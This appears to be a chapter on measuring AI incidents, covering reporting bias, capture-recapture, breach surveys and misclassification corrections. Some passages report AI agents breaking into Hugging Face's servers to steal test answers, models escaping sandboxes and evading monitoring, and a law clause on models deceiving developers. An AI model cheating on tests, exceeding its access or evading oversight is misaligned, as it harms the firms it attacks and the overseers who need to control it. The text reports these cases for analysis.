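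Unequal attention can create a false link between two features of an incident. Suppose famous and obscure companies each have 1,000 incidents, of which 100 are severe. Journalists report half of the severe ones at both, but they report 10 percent of the minor ones at famous companies and only 1 percent at obscure ones:

| | Severe incidents recorded | Minor incidents recorded | Severe share in the records | True severe share |
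|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous companies | 50 | 90 | 36% | 10% |
| Obscure companies | 50 | 9 | 85% | 10% |

The companies are equally dangerous, but journalists ignore most small failures at firms that few readers have heard of. As a result, a comparison of the two rows makes obscure companies' systems seem to fail far more dangerously.

Some incidents escape notice even inside a company that looks for them. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. People such as engineers and customers reported 38.3 percent of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7 percent in other cloud services. Automated monitors detected the rest.

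The gap has ordinary explanations. Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or in preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of the monitors from tools for other kinds of service. Monitors can easily count failed requests, but they record a fluent wrong answer as a success, so users often have to spot it. Microsoft's monitors may also have improved since early 2024.

The 38.3 percent is a share of detected incidents, so it can't be used to estimate how many incidents both the monitors and people missed. Users probably complain more readily about a rude answer than about a slightly wrong figure in a long table. If so, obvious faults are overrepresented even in Microsoft's internal records.

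### The Hugging Face breach and what followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. According to Pho's (2026) story for Mission Local, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, around 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

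This incident passed every filter, but attribution took time. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED, a Californian broadcaster. Without that connection, the event might have entered the statistics as an ordinary break-in by an unknown attacker. Hugging Face is also a technology company able to notice an intruder, whereas a small firm could have missed the same attack.

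OpenAI and a group of outside investigators voluntarily made the details public. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, notes that the public learned of this and similar incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, the firms their agents had breached, and government evaluators. No reporting law had forced a company to publish any of them.

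The Hugging Face breach prompted a search for similar incidents, and developers soon found some at other firms that had not been discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A chart of incidents by publication date would show a wave after the breach, even though most of the 19 happened before it.

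Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining a much larger number of episodes, tens of thousands, in which models had done something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included escapes from sandboxes (closed test environments) and attempts to get around monitoring. Unnamed sources told Mills that the episodes had occurred in testing and in the real world, and that most were not known to have caused real-world harm.

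Dividing 19 by, say, 20,000 would not show that fewer than one incident in a thousand becomes public, because the larger number covers two companies, includes failed attempts, and comes partly from tests in which staff deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Many of these episodes would not meet the AIID's definition of a harm or near harm, so the scope filter would rightly exclude them.

The larger number also depends on how much the companies test. Mills reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 percent of runs in one set of adversarial tests, where it couldn't complete the task without escaping. At that rate, doubling the runs from 100,000 to 200,000 would double the episodes from 1,500 to 3,000, with no change in the model. The report is therefore good evidence that the published cases are a small selection, but it doesn't show how many harmful incidents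 are missing.

The breach could also produce more database entries long after the event. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November and that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices. News of the lawsuit came months after the AIM's four-day window had closed. It also added a new reported cause, given by the attorney general, who has to persuade a court that OpenAI was at fault.

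### Why California did not require a report

A California law known as SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal website.

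At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold". The likely reason is the law's narrow definition, which appears in a California State Assembly committee's analysis and which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. It covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
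- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Fortune (2026). The Hugging Face breach is not known to have injured anyone or caused damage on that scale. Losing control of hundreds of agents did not make the breach reportable, because the law also requires death or injury. The provision on deception comes closest to covering the breach, but the state would have had to conclude that the agents deceived OpenAI itself and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

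The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly. Its definition covers serious harm to property and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as death, serious harm to health and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the breach, according to GovAI. But neither the Act nor SB 53 requires authorities to publish the reports they receive, so a company could obey both laws without its incidents appearing in a public database.

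California also receives information that the public may never see. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, large developers must send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The law requires the office to show reports about internal use only to staff who need them.

These rules may change. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. But New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition, and Matias and Zhang argue that it gives some actors a reason to avoid reporting. If legislators widened the duty and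 published the reports, the number of recorded incidents would jump in the first year, even if the models behaved as before.

### Weights and bounds

If researchers know the chance that an incident enters a repository, they can correct for it by counting each entry more than once:

estimated total = recorded incidents ÷ inclusion chance

In the opening example, each case of bad advice gets a weight of 20 (1 ÷ 0.05) and each wrongful refusal a weight of 200 (1 ÷ 0.005). Both weighted totals equal the true 1,000. The method is simple, but it magnifies any error. With only 5 recorded refusals, chance alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval for their total of about 320 to 2,330. If the inclusion chance for refusals is really 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the true total is 500. If a harm has no chance of entering the repository, weighting can't recover it, because there are no entries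 to weight.

To estimate the chance that an incident enters a database, researchers need a separate list of incidents. For example, they could check how many of the complaints a hospital received about its AI tools in a year are in the AIID. Chincholikar and Chawla's result allows the same kind of estimate for securities filings. Since 4 of 307 known incidents were found in filings, each incident found in a filing would represent about 77 similar incidents, with a confidence interval of about 30 to 250. This estimate applies only to incidents that resemble those in the study.

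When researchers can't estimate the chance that an incident enters a database, they can still set limits on the total harm. Mengesha and colleagues treat recorded incidents as a lower bound, which holds if the entries are genuine and duplicates have been removed. An upper bound needs an assumption about how low that chance could be.

Suppose experts estimate that the repository captures 2 to 10 percent of cases of bad medical advice and 0.1 to 1 percent of wrongful loan refusals. The 50 recorded cases of bad advice would then represent 500 to 2,500 real ones, and the 5 recorded refusals would represent 500 to 5,000. Bad advice could be five times as common as wrongful refusals or a tenth as common, so we can't tell from the records which happens more often.

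Bounds are more useful when the recorded change is large. Suppose recorded cases of bad advice tripled, and the experts were confident that the chance of a case being recorded had at most doubled. Real cases must then have risen by at least 50%.

### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two lists of incidents to estimate how many incidents are missing from both. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use the same method to estimate how many cases of a disease appear in neither of two registries.

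Let N be the unknown total number of incidents. List A has n₁ of them, list B has n₂, and m are on both. If being on one list doesn't affect the chance of being on the other, list A should contain about the same share of list B's incidents as of all incidents:

m ÷ n₂ ≈ n₁ ÷ N, and therefore N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) ÷ m

Suppose list A has 120 incidents, list B has 200, and they share 60. List A contains 60 of list B's 200 incidents, or 30 percent. If it also contains 30 percent of all incidents, its 120 entries imply a total of 400. Statisticians usually prefer a slightly different formula, which reduces the error in small samples and still works if the lists have nothing in common:

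N ≈ (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1 = 121 × 201 ÷ 61 − 1 ≈ 398

The lists contain 260 different incidents between them (120 + 200 − 60), so about 138 are missing from both. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the total is 340 to 456, but it accounts only for random variation, not for possible dependence between the lists.

For AI incident repositories, that possibility is close to a certainty. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents and newspapers covered only 400. The editors of list A find 30 percent of the covered incidents (120), the editors of list B independently find 50 percent (200), and 15 percent (60) appear on both lists. These are the lists in the example, and the estimate of 398 is very close to the number of incidents in the news, but it leaves out the 600 that no newspaper covered.

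An incident in the news is more likely to be on both lists, so the overlap is larger than it would be for independent lists. Since the overlap is in the denominator, the estimate comes out too low. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AIID and the AIM probably share many of their sources, so comparing the two would mostly estimate how many incidents reached the news. Adding a third repository based on news would not help much, because it would miss the same events.

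Missed matches raise the estimate instead. If the two lists describe 20 of their 60 shared incidents too differently for anyone to match them, the apparent overlap drops to 40 and the estimate rises to 592. Duplicates also raise it. If 40 of list B's 200 entries are repeats, the list has only 160 incidents, and the estimate should be 318 instead of 398. Because the AIM has many duplicates, the errors could partly cancel out and produce a believable total by coincidence.

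A better second list would come from sources that don't rely on the news, such as insurers, hospitals or a regulator that handles complaints. Severe incidents would still be more likely to appear on both lists, so researchers should make a separate estimate for each level of severity. They should also make a separate estimate for each cause. If list A contained 30 percent of malfunctions but only 5 percent of misuse cases, its raw shares would be badly misleading, and researchers could use the two percentages to reweight them.

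### Lessons from drug side effects

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, so researchers have had time to measure how many side effects go unreported. They find cases by searching patients' records or following patients closely, then check how many were reported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries. The median under-reporting rate was 94 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82 to 98 percent.

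In the median study, about 6 percent of side effects reached the regulator, close to the 5 percent in the invented example about medical advice. But the share varied enough between studies to change how many cases each report represents. At 18 percent, a report represents between five and six cases, and at 2 percent it represents 50. In some studies of general practice, about 5 percent of all reactions were reported, compared with 20 percent of the more serious ones, so reports from those practices would make side effects look more severe than they usually are.

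These rates can't be applied to AI incidents, but there are reasons to expect AI reporting to be no better. Doctors can examine the patient, know which drugs the patient takes, and have an official form for reporting suspected reactions. Someone harmed by a scoring model may not know the model exists. But a fatal self-driving car crash is much harder to overlook than a rash caused by a drug.

Publicity can multiply reports of a drug's side effects without any matching change in the drug. In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the inactive ingredients and appearance of the tablets sold in New Zealand but kept the active ingredient. Regulators there had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years. They received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, roughly a 2,000-fold increase in the yearly rate (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health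 scare*, 2009). Some patients may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but hardly enough to explain such a large increase.

Faasse, Gamble and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of television coverage on the number and type of symptoms reported during a health scare*, found that after television reports named particular symptoms, patients reported those symptoms more often. News about one kind of AI failure could shift the mix of recorded causes in the same way.

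Publicity doesn't always cause a surge in reports. *Stimulated Reporting* (Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues, 2014) examined reports to the US Food and Drug Administration before and after its safety alerts and found little sign of a general increase. A surge can also correct an earlier undercount. After the Hugging Face breach, AI developers found real incidents that were missing from earlier counts.

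To tell whether harm has increased or only reporting has, someone has to keep the search effort constant. An AI company could take the same number of randomly chosen agent transcripts from every month, before and after the publicity, and have the same reviewers check them under the same rules. If the share with serious misbehaviour stayed flat while public reports rose sharply, the rise would be due to reporting. Outsiders who have only news articles can't run this check, because the articles leave out events that nobody reported.

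## What breach surveys measure when they ask about AI

Breach surveys can capture some of the events that never become news, because researchers ask organisations directly and don't name them in the results. In 2026, at least six surveys reported the share of organisations that had had an incident involving an AI agent, with figures ranging from 47 to 98 percent.

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that promotes good practice in computer security, released two of the six surveys within a week. Its survey for Zenity, *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), put the share at 47 percent, and its survey for Token Security, *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), put it at 65 percent. The software company Gravitee reported 88 percent, according to CIO Dive (2026), and the data-protection company AvePoint reported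 88.4 percent in *The State of AI 2026* (2026). The highest figure is in Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026), a study supported by Rubrik, which sells tools for undoing agents' mistakes. The technology news site VentureBeat reported 54 percent in *The agent security gap*.

| Result | Survey | Who answered | Published wording | Suspected incidents or near misses | Period |
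|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals, online | "a security incident involving an AI agent" | Not stated | Past year |
| 54% | VentureBeat, no outside sponsor named | 107 people at organisations with over 100 employees, self-selected | "confirmed agent security incident" or "near-miss caught before harm" | Near misses count | Past 12 months |
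| 65% | Cloud Security Alliance, paid for by Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals, online | "AI agent-related incidents" | Not stated | Past 12 months |
| 88% | Gravitee's own | 919 executives and practitioners | "experienced or suspected" a security or data privacy incident | Suspected incidents count | Last 12 months |
| 88.4% | AvePoint's own | 750 IT, security and AI leaders | "at least one agent-related security incident" | Not stated | Past year |
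| 98% | Economist Enterprise, supported by Rubrik | 804 senior managers at firms with revenue of at least $500 million, all running agents | "a disruptive agent-related incident" | Not stated | None given |

These wordings come from the announcements, and respondents may have seen different questions. Gravitee's sample is also less clear than the table suggests. According to Shadow AI Watch, some of Gravitee's data came from a second survey, of 750 technology executives.

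### How much the wording can explain

Counting near misses makes the largest visible difference. In VentureBeat's survey, 18 percent of respondents had a confirmed incident and another 36 percent had a near miss, so including near misses triples the total. In a survey by the software company FusionAuth, described in *Report Connects AI Security Confidence, Likelihood of Breach*, 65 percent had a confirmed incident involving AI and identity systems and 23 percent had a near miss. The same answers could therefore be reported as 65 percent or 88 percent. These numbers match the Token Security and Gravitee figures by coincidence.

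Gravitee's wording includes incidents that a firm only suspected, and the announcement doesn't separate them from the rest. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* drops this qualification and repeats the figure as 88 percent who "reported" incidents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 65 percent of enterprises had an agent act outside its intended scope and that, "of those", 29 percent saw measurable harm and 36 percent caught a near miss. Since 29 and 36 add up to 65, they must be percentages of all the enterprises. Taking "of those" literally would put the harmed share at 19 percent instead of 29.

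Surveys that use a stricter term usually report lower figures. In NeuralTrust's *The State of AI Agent Security 2026* (2026), one organisation in five had an agent-related breach, close to VentureBeat's 18 percent for confirmed incidents. NeuralTrust also sells AI security, so a commercial interest doesn't always produce a high figure.

But "breach" doesn't have a fixed meaning in these surveys. AvePoint's page describes the same 88.4 percent of organisations as having had a "security incident" and, elsewhere, a "breach". *The State of AI 2026* (2026), by AvePoint's survey partner Osterman Research, uses "security incident". AvePoint also reports that 62 to 72 percent of organisations confident in their controls had an incident of unauthorised access related to AI, but later writes that nearly nine in ten of the confident companies "were breached". If a breach means that someone accessed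 data without permission, 62 to 72 percent is the better figure for this group.

Survey results also depend on which organisations are included. Everyone in the Economist Enterprise study ran AI agents, and a firm without agents can hardly have an agent incident. NeuralTrust found that 72 percent of organisations had implemented agents or were scaling them up. If 98 percent of those had an incident and the rest had none, the share among all organisations would be 71 percent. Large firms also report more. VentureBeat's figure was 49 percent for organisations with up to 1,000 employees and 63 percent for larger ones. The Economist Enterprise question also set no time limit, but this probably raised its result less, because few firms had been running agents for much more than a year.

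A rise in actual incidents over time can't explain the ranking of the results, because VentureBeat ran its survey in June 2026, months after the CSA and Economist Enterprise had finished theirs, and got the second-lowest figure.

The two CSA surveys come closest to a controlled comparison, since the same organisation surveyed similar numbers of people in the same professions online, but their results differ by 18 percentage points. If both had been random samples, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would run from about 11 to 25 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The second survey took place two to four months later, and its subject may have been wider. Token Security's *65 Percent of Enterprises Have Already Experienced AI Agent Security Incidents* describes the figure as covering "an AI agent or autonomous workflow", and some people would count an ordinary scheduled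 script as an autonomous workflow. According to the CSA, no respondent to the Token Security survey reported an incident without material business impact. In everyday experience, many security incidents have no serious consequences, which suggests that respondents left out the trivial ones or that the form gave them no easy way to report them.

Both sponsors helped write the questionnaires, and the CSA's analysts did the analysis. A sponsor can also overstate a result afterwards. In the Zenity survey, 53 percent of organisations reported that agents had exceeded their intended permissions, and 8 percent said this never happened. The other 39 percent gave some other answer, perhaps that they didn't know. Zenity's chief executive nevertheless described such violations as routine "for 9 in 10 organizations", a figure that requires counting everyone who did not say "never" as a yes.

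None of the six teams reported using a random sample, and people who have just dealt with an agent incident are probably more willing to answer questions about one. Suppose 30 percent of firms had an incident and their staff were three times as likely to take part as everyone else. Then 56 percent of respondents would report an incident (90 ÷ (90 + 70)), even if everyone answered accurately.

Together, these differences could plausibly produce most of the 51-point spread. Nobody can say how much each contributes, because the surveys differ in several ways at once. A research firm could find out cheaply by randomly assigning each respondent in a single sample one of the competing wordings.

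Comparisons within a survey have the same weaknesses and rest on fewer answers. VentureBeat reports an incident or near miss at 47 of the 74 organisations whose agents shared login credentials (63.5 percent), and at 9 of the 22 where every agent had its own (40.9 percent). It calls this an association, not proof of a cause, but adds that the 23-point gap "suggests significance". A standard calculation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the gap of about −1 to 46 points, so the result would be compatible with no difference even if the sample were random.

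### A study of breached organisations only

The best-known breach survey is a yearly study of organisations that have had a data breach. The Ponemon Institute, a research organisation, carries it out, and the technology company IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, Ponemon recruited 600 organisations in 16 countries and regions that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Its researchers held 3,470 interviews with people who had first-hand knowledge of the breaches. They excluded very small and very large breaches, keeping those with between 2,960 and 113,620 compromised records. A different set of organisations takes part each year, matched to earlier sets on characteristics such as industry, size and location.

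A study like this covers only organisations that had a breach, so it can describe breaches but can't show how common they are. Suppose 13 percent of those organisations had an AI system breached, and one in ten of all organisations has a breach in a given year. Then 1.3 percent of all organisations would have an AI system breached that year.

IBM acknowledges the survey's limits at the very end of the report. It says margins of error don't apply because "our sampling methods weren't scientific". Ponemon used its judgement to choose the sampling frame (the set of organisations that could have been selected), and IBM believes this favours organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes. Nobody tested whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that took part. IBM also concedes that respondents may not have answered accurately or truthfully, and that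 it can't determine how far factors left out of the analysis might explain the results.

That last admission is hard to reconcile with the causal language elsewhere. According to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), attacks that used AI added an average of $1 million per breach. That figure is the difference between their average cost of $6 million and the overall average of $4.99 million. But IBM also found that these attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, and breaches in financial services cost an average of $6.3 million across all attack methods. Part of the extra $1 million could therefore reflect which industries the attackers chose. To separate the effect of AI from that of industry, an analyst would have to compare breaches with and without AI in the same industry.

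Of the organisations whose AI models or applications were breached, 97 percent in 2025 and 92 percent in 2026 said they had lacked proper AI access controls. Hindsight bias may have raised both figures. The whole 2026 sample offers a rough comparison. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that only 40 percent of it used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60 percent did not. Weak controls were thus the norm even where nobody had attacked the AI. The gap between 60 and 92 percent may well be real, but it is much smaller than a reader would assume from the 92 percent figure alone.

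### Breaches of AI systems, and the people who weren't sure

The 2025 report puts the share of organisations with a breach of their own AI models or applications at 13 percent. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), which covers 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026, puts it at more than 20 percent. A law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), gives the exact figure as 21 percent. That is a rise from about 78 organisations to about 126.

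In 2025, however, another 8 percent were unsure whether their breach had involved an AI system. If all of those breaches had involved one, the 2025 figure would also have been 21 percent. The whole increase could therefore reflect organisations getting better at identifying whether AI was involved, though this is unlikely. Knowing how many were unsure in 2026 would help to settle this.

The same explanation doesn't account for the rise in incidents involving "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. According to Baker Donelson, 20 percent of organisations reported such incidents in 2025 and 43 percent in 2026. Even if all of the 11 percent who were unsure in 2025 had had one, the total would have been only 31 percent. Something else must have changed, whether the number of incidents, the sample, the question or what people understood by the term.

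### The 56 percent rise

IBM's figures for attackers' use of AI attracted the most attention. In the 2025 report, attackers used AI in 16 percent of breaches. In 2026 IBM announced that one in four malicious breaches were AI-enabled, "a 56% increase over last year". IBM evidently compared 25 percent with 16 percent, since 25 divided by 16 is 1.56. As published, though, the 2025 figure is a share of all breaches, while the 2026 figure is a share of only malicious breaches, which exclude those that began with human error or an IT failure.

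Malicious attacks made up 55 percent of breaches in 2026 and 51 percent the year before, according to FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). That is enough to work out what each possible reading would mean for the number of AI-assisted breaches in the sample:

| What the two percentages are shares of | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All breaches, then malicious breaches (as published) | 96 | 83 | down 14% |
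| Malicious breaches in both years | 49 | 83 | up 69% |
| All breaches in both years | 96 | 150 | up 56% |

A repeated question normally goes to the same group each year, so IBM may have described the group loosely in one of the two reports. Other accounts don't settle whether it did. FM magazine and Underhill (2026), in *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, both describe the 2026 group as organisations that had a malicious attack. IBM's *More Than One in Five Malicious UK Breaches are AI Generated* (2026) gives the figure as "more than one in four organisations globally", without mentioning malice, and Security Management gives it as one in four data breaches. Taken literally, IBM's two main statements imply that the share of all breaches fell slightly.

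Even if the groups match, the 56 percent is a rise in the share of malicious breaches that involved AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) presents it as an "increase in AI-driven attacks". Ponemon recruits about 600 breached organisations every year, whether breaches are becoming more common or rarer, so its data can't show how many attacks there were. If 16 of 100 malicious breaches involved AI in one year and 16 of 64 did in the next, the share would rise from 16 to 25 percent while the number of breaches involving AI stayed the same.

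National figures rest on very few cases. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach in the Benelux Rises* (2026) reports that AI enabled 26 percent of malicious breaches in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. These countries supplied 5 percent of the 2025 sample, or about 30 organisations. If their share was similar in 2026 and about half of the breaches were malicious, the 26 percent represents four or five breaches.

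### How a victim would know that the attacker used AI

IBM's UK page describes the attacks counted in this one figure as "AI Generated" in the headline, "AI-driven" in the opening sentence and "AI-enabled" further down. To most readers, an AI-generated email is one that a model wrote, an AI-driven attack sounds like one that AI directed, and an AI-enabled attack sounds like one that would have failed without AI. Survey respondents can seldom know directly whether any of these descriptions is true, because the evidence is on the attacker's computer.

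Victims can guess more accurately about some types of attack than others. Deepfake impersonation made up 45 percent of the AI-enabled attacks in 2026. If an employee sent money after a video call with the finance director, the company can ask the director whether she made the call. If she didn't, and the face on the screen looked like hers, AI is by far the most likely explanation. A voice on the telephone is weaker evidence, because a person could have imitated it.

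Malware accounted for another 19 percent. Analysts can be confident that AI was involved when a program contacts a language model as it runs, because they can observe the contact. If the attacker only used a model to write the code, the program may contain no trace of it.

Phishing is the hardest to judge because a polite, fluent email could come from a model or from a criminal who writes well. Victims may report AI based on little more than the quality of the writing, or fail to report it because the model wrote like a careless colleague.

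Judging by IBM's figures, respondents seem to count the AI they notice. In 2025, phishing and similar messages made up 37 percent of the attacks involving AI, and deepfakes 35 percent. A year later, phishing had fallen to 17 percent (19 in Baker Donelson's summary). Attacks involving AI accounted for 16 percent of breaches in the first year and 25 percent in the second, so AI-written phishing fell from about 6 percent of all breaches to about 4, while deepfakes rose from about 6 percent to 11. This assumes that the base for IBM's percentages stayed the same. If it changed as published, phishing fell more steeply.

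Criminals are unlikely to have used language models less for phishing in 2026 than in 2025. The survey's list of answers may have changed, or fluent phishing may have become so common that staff no longer think of it as an AI attack. Either would mean that the rate of misclassification differed between the two years.

### When few firms have had the incident

In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley made one of the oldest criticisms of such surveys, that they can overcount rare events. When nearly everyone in a sample is not a victim, the only mistake most respondents can make is to report an incident that did not happen. Even a few such mistakes can outnumber the true reports.

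Suppose a survey covers 1,000 firms. Of those that had an incident, 80 percent report it, and 3 percent of the others report one by mistake:

| True share with an incident | Correct "yes" answers | Mistaken "yes" answers | Share the survey finds | "Yes" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 30 | 3.8% | 79% |
| 10% | 80 | 27 | 10.7% | 25% |
| 50% | 400 | 15 | 41.5% | 4% |

False positives inflate the measured rate of a rare incident in a survey, just as they inflate the count of a rare cause in a repository. When 50 percent of firms have had an incident, false positives have little effect, and the larger error comes from the 100 firms that had an incident and didn't mention it.

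A false-positive rate of a few percent is plausible. In *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use* (1997), David Hemenway, a public health researcher, cites a poll of some 1,500 Americans in which 10 percent said they had seen a spacecraft from another planet. Of those, 6 percent said they had been in personal contact with aliens. If the same share of all American adults claimed contact, that would be more than a million people.

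Florêncio and Herley were mainly concerned with estimates of financial losses, which a single answer can distort more. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000, and researchers apply the average to 200 million adults, that one claim adds $10 billion to the national loss. Such errors don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero.

The high figures in the agent surveys probably reflect a broad question that respondents answered correctly, counting every suspicion and every agent that did something odd. The rare-event problem is a much less plausible explanation. If 20 percent of firms had really had an incident and all of them reported it, 85 percent of the remaining firms would have to say "yes" by mistake to bring the total to 88 percent, and people don't misremember on that scale.

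The problem returns when analysts divide the answers into finer categories, as IBM does. Of the 78 or so organisations with a breached AI system in 2025, about 19 (24 percent) said the attackers had used model inversion, a technique for reconstructing a model's training data from its outputs. The technique is difficult and leaves the victim little evidence beyond a large number of unusual queries. If ten of the 600 organisations surveyed had misunderstood the term, less than 2 percent of the sample would account for more than half of the 19.

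IBM's average cost for model inversion in 2026, $6.07 million, has the same weakness. If the average is based on about 30 organisations, one that overstated its costs by $30 million would raise it by $1 million. IBM excludes very large breaches, which makes an error of that size less likely.

### What random sampling would add

The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey* selects businesses at random and weights the answers so that the result represents businesses of all sizes. In the 2025 edition, 43 percent of about 2,200 businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Because the sample is random, the government's researchers, unlike IBM's, can properly calculate a margin of error, which is two or three percentage points for a sample of this size.

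The survey's result also depends heavily on which businesses and incidents are counted. The share was 74 percent among large businesses, compared with 43 percent overall. The 43 percent includes attempts that did no damage, most of them phishing emails. When the researchers counted only businesses that had been victims of a cyber crime, the share was 20 percent.

Random selection can make a survey sample representative, but it doesn't make the answers accurate. A randomly chosen manager is no more likely to know whether an AI model wrote a phishing email than one who volunteered. Firms can also decline to take part, and the firms that decline may differ from those that respond.

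IBM's design is better than a random survey for collecting enough AI-system breaches to study their causes. Suppose 2 percent of firms have an AI system breached in a given year. A random survey of 2,000 firms would find about 40 of them. Ponemon surveyed only organisations that had had a breach, and found about 126 among 602. Case-control studies of rare diseases start from patients for the same reason. The 2026 study found that the most common causes of AI-system breaches were compromised connections to other software and badly configured cloud services, each cited in 27 percent of cases. Knowing this is useful to anyone securing an AI system, even if the true figure is 20 or 35 percent.

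A survey with a skewed sample can still show a trend if the skew stays the same, which is why researchers match each year's organisations to the previous year's. The trend becomes unreliable if the question wording, the group used to calculate the percentages, or respondents' ability to detect AI changes between years. IBM's figures for 2025 and 2026 give reason to suspect that all three changed.

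Researchers could remove much of the uncertainty by adding one question that asks respondents who blame AI how they know. Respondents could choose between an investigator's finding, the organisation's own logs, a security product's alert and an impression. Readers could then see how many of IBM's attributions to AI rest on evidence and how many rest on an impression, such as that an email was unusually well written.

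## Correcting the counts for misassigned causes

An analyst who knows how often people record the wrong cause can work back from the recorded share to the true one, even without knowing which individual answers are wrong. Two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. It starts from the earlier equation for recorded totals, written here in shares:

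recorded share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true share gives:

recorded share = true share × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing leaves the true share alone on one side:

true share = (recorded share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the earlier example, recorded malfunctions rose from 310 to 425 per 1,000 incidents because coders began to look harder for them. With the first year's sensitivity of 80 percent and specificity of 90 percent, the formula gives a corrected share of (0.31 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70, or 30 percent. With the second year's sensitivity of 95 percent and specificity of 80 percent, it gives (0.425 − 0.20) ÷ 0.75, which is also 30 percent. The correction removes the false rise only because we know the exact error rates for each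 year in this example.

In practice, error rates are estimates, and a few cases can change them a great deal. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to 225 pregnant people in East Africa, 12 of whom (5.3 percent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Another study had tried the test on 221 people with HIV and 32 without, and found a sensitivity of 94.1 percent and a specificity of 96.9 percent. With these rates, the corrected share is 2.4 percent. Without the single false positive among the 32 people, the specificity would have been 100 percent and the corrected share 5.7 percent. The standard error of the 2.4 percent estimate is 3.7 percentage points, so a simple 95 percent interval runs from below zero to almost 10 percent.

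The formula corrects only for misclassification and can't add incidents that never entered the data. An analyst can combine it with the weights used for selection bias. Edwards and colleagues did this because nineteen other participants had refused the test. They first reweighted the results to represent everyone, which raised the recorded share to 5.4 percent, and then corrected that figure to 2.5 percent.

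### IBM's rise under different error rates

IBM reported that attackers used AI in 16 percent of breaches in its 2025 study and 25 percent in its 2026 study. Nobody has measured how accurately IBM's respondents recognise an AI attack, so all the error rates in this table are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that both percentages describe the same kind of breach, but IBM's wording does not make this clear.

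| Sensitivity and specificity, 2025 | Sensitivity and specificity, 2026 | True share, 2025 | True share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 95% | 60% and 95% | 20% | 36% |
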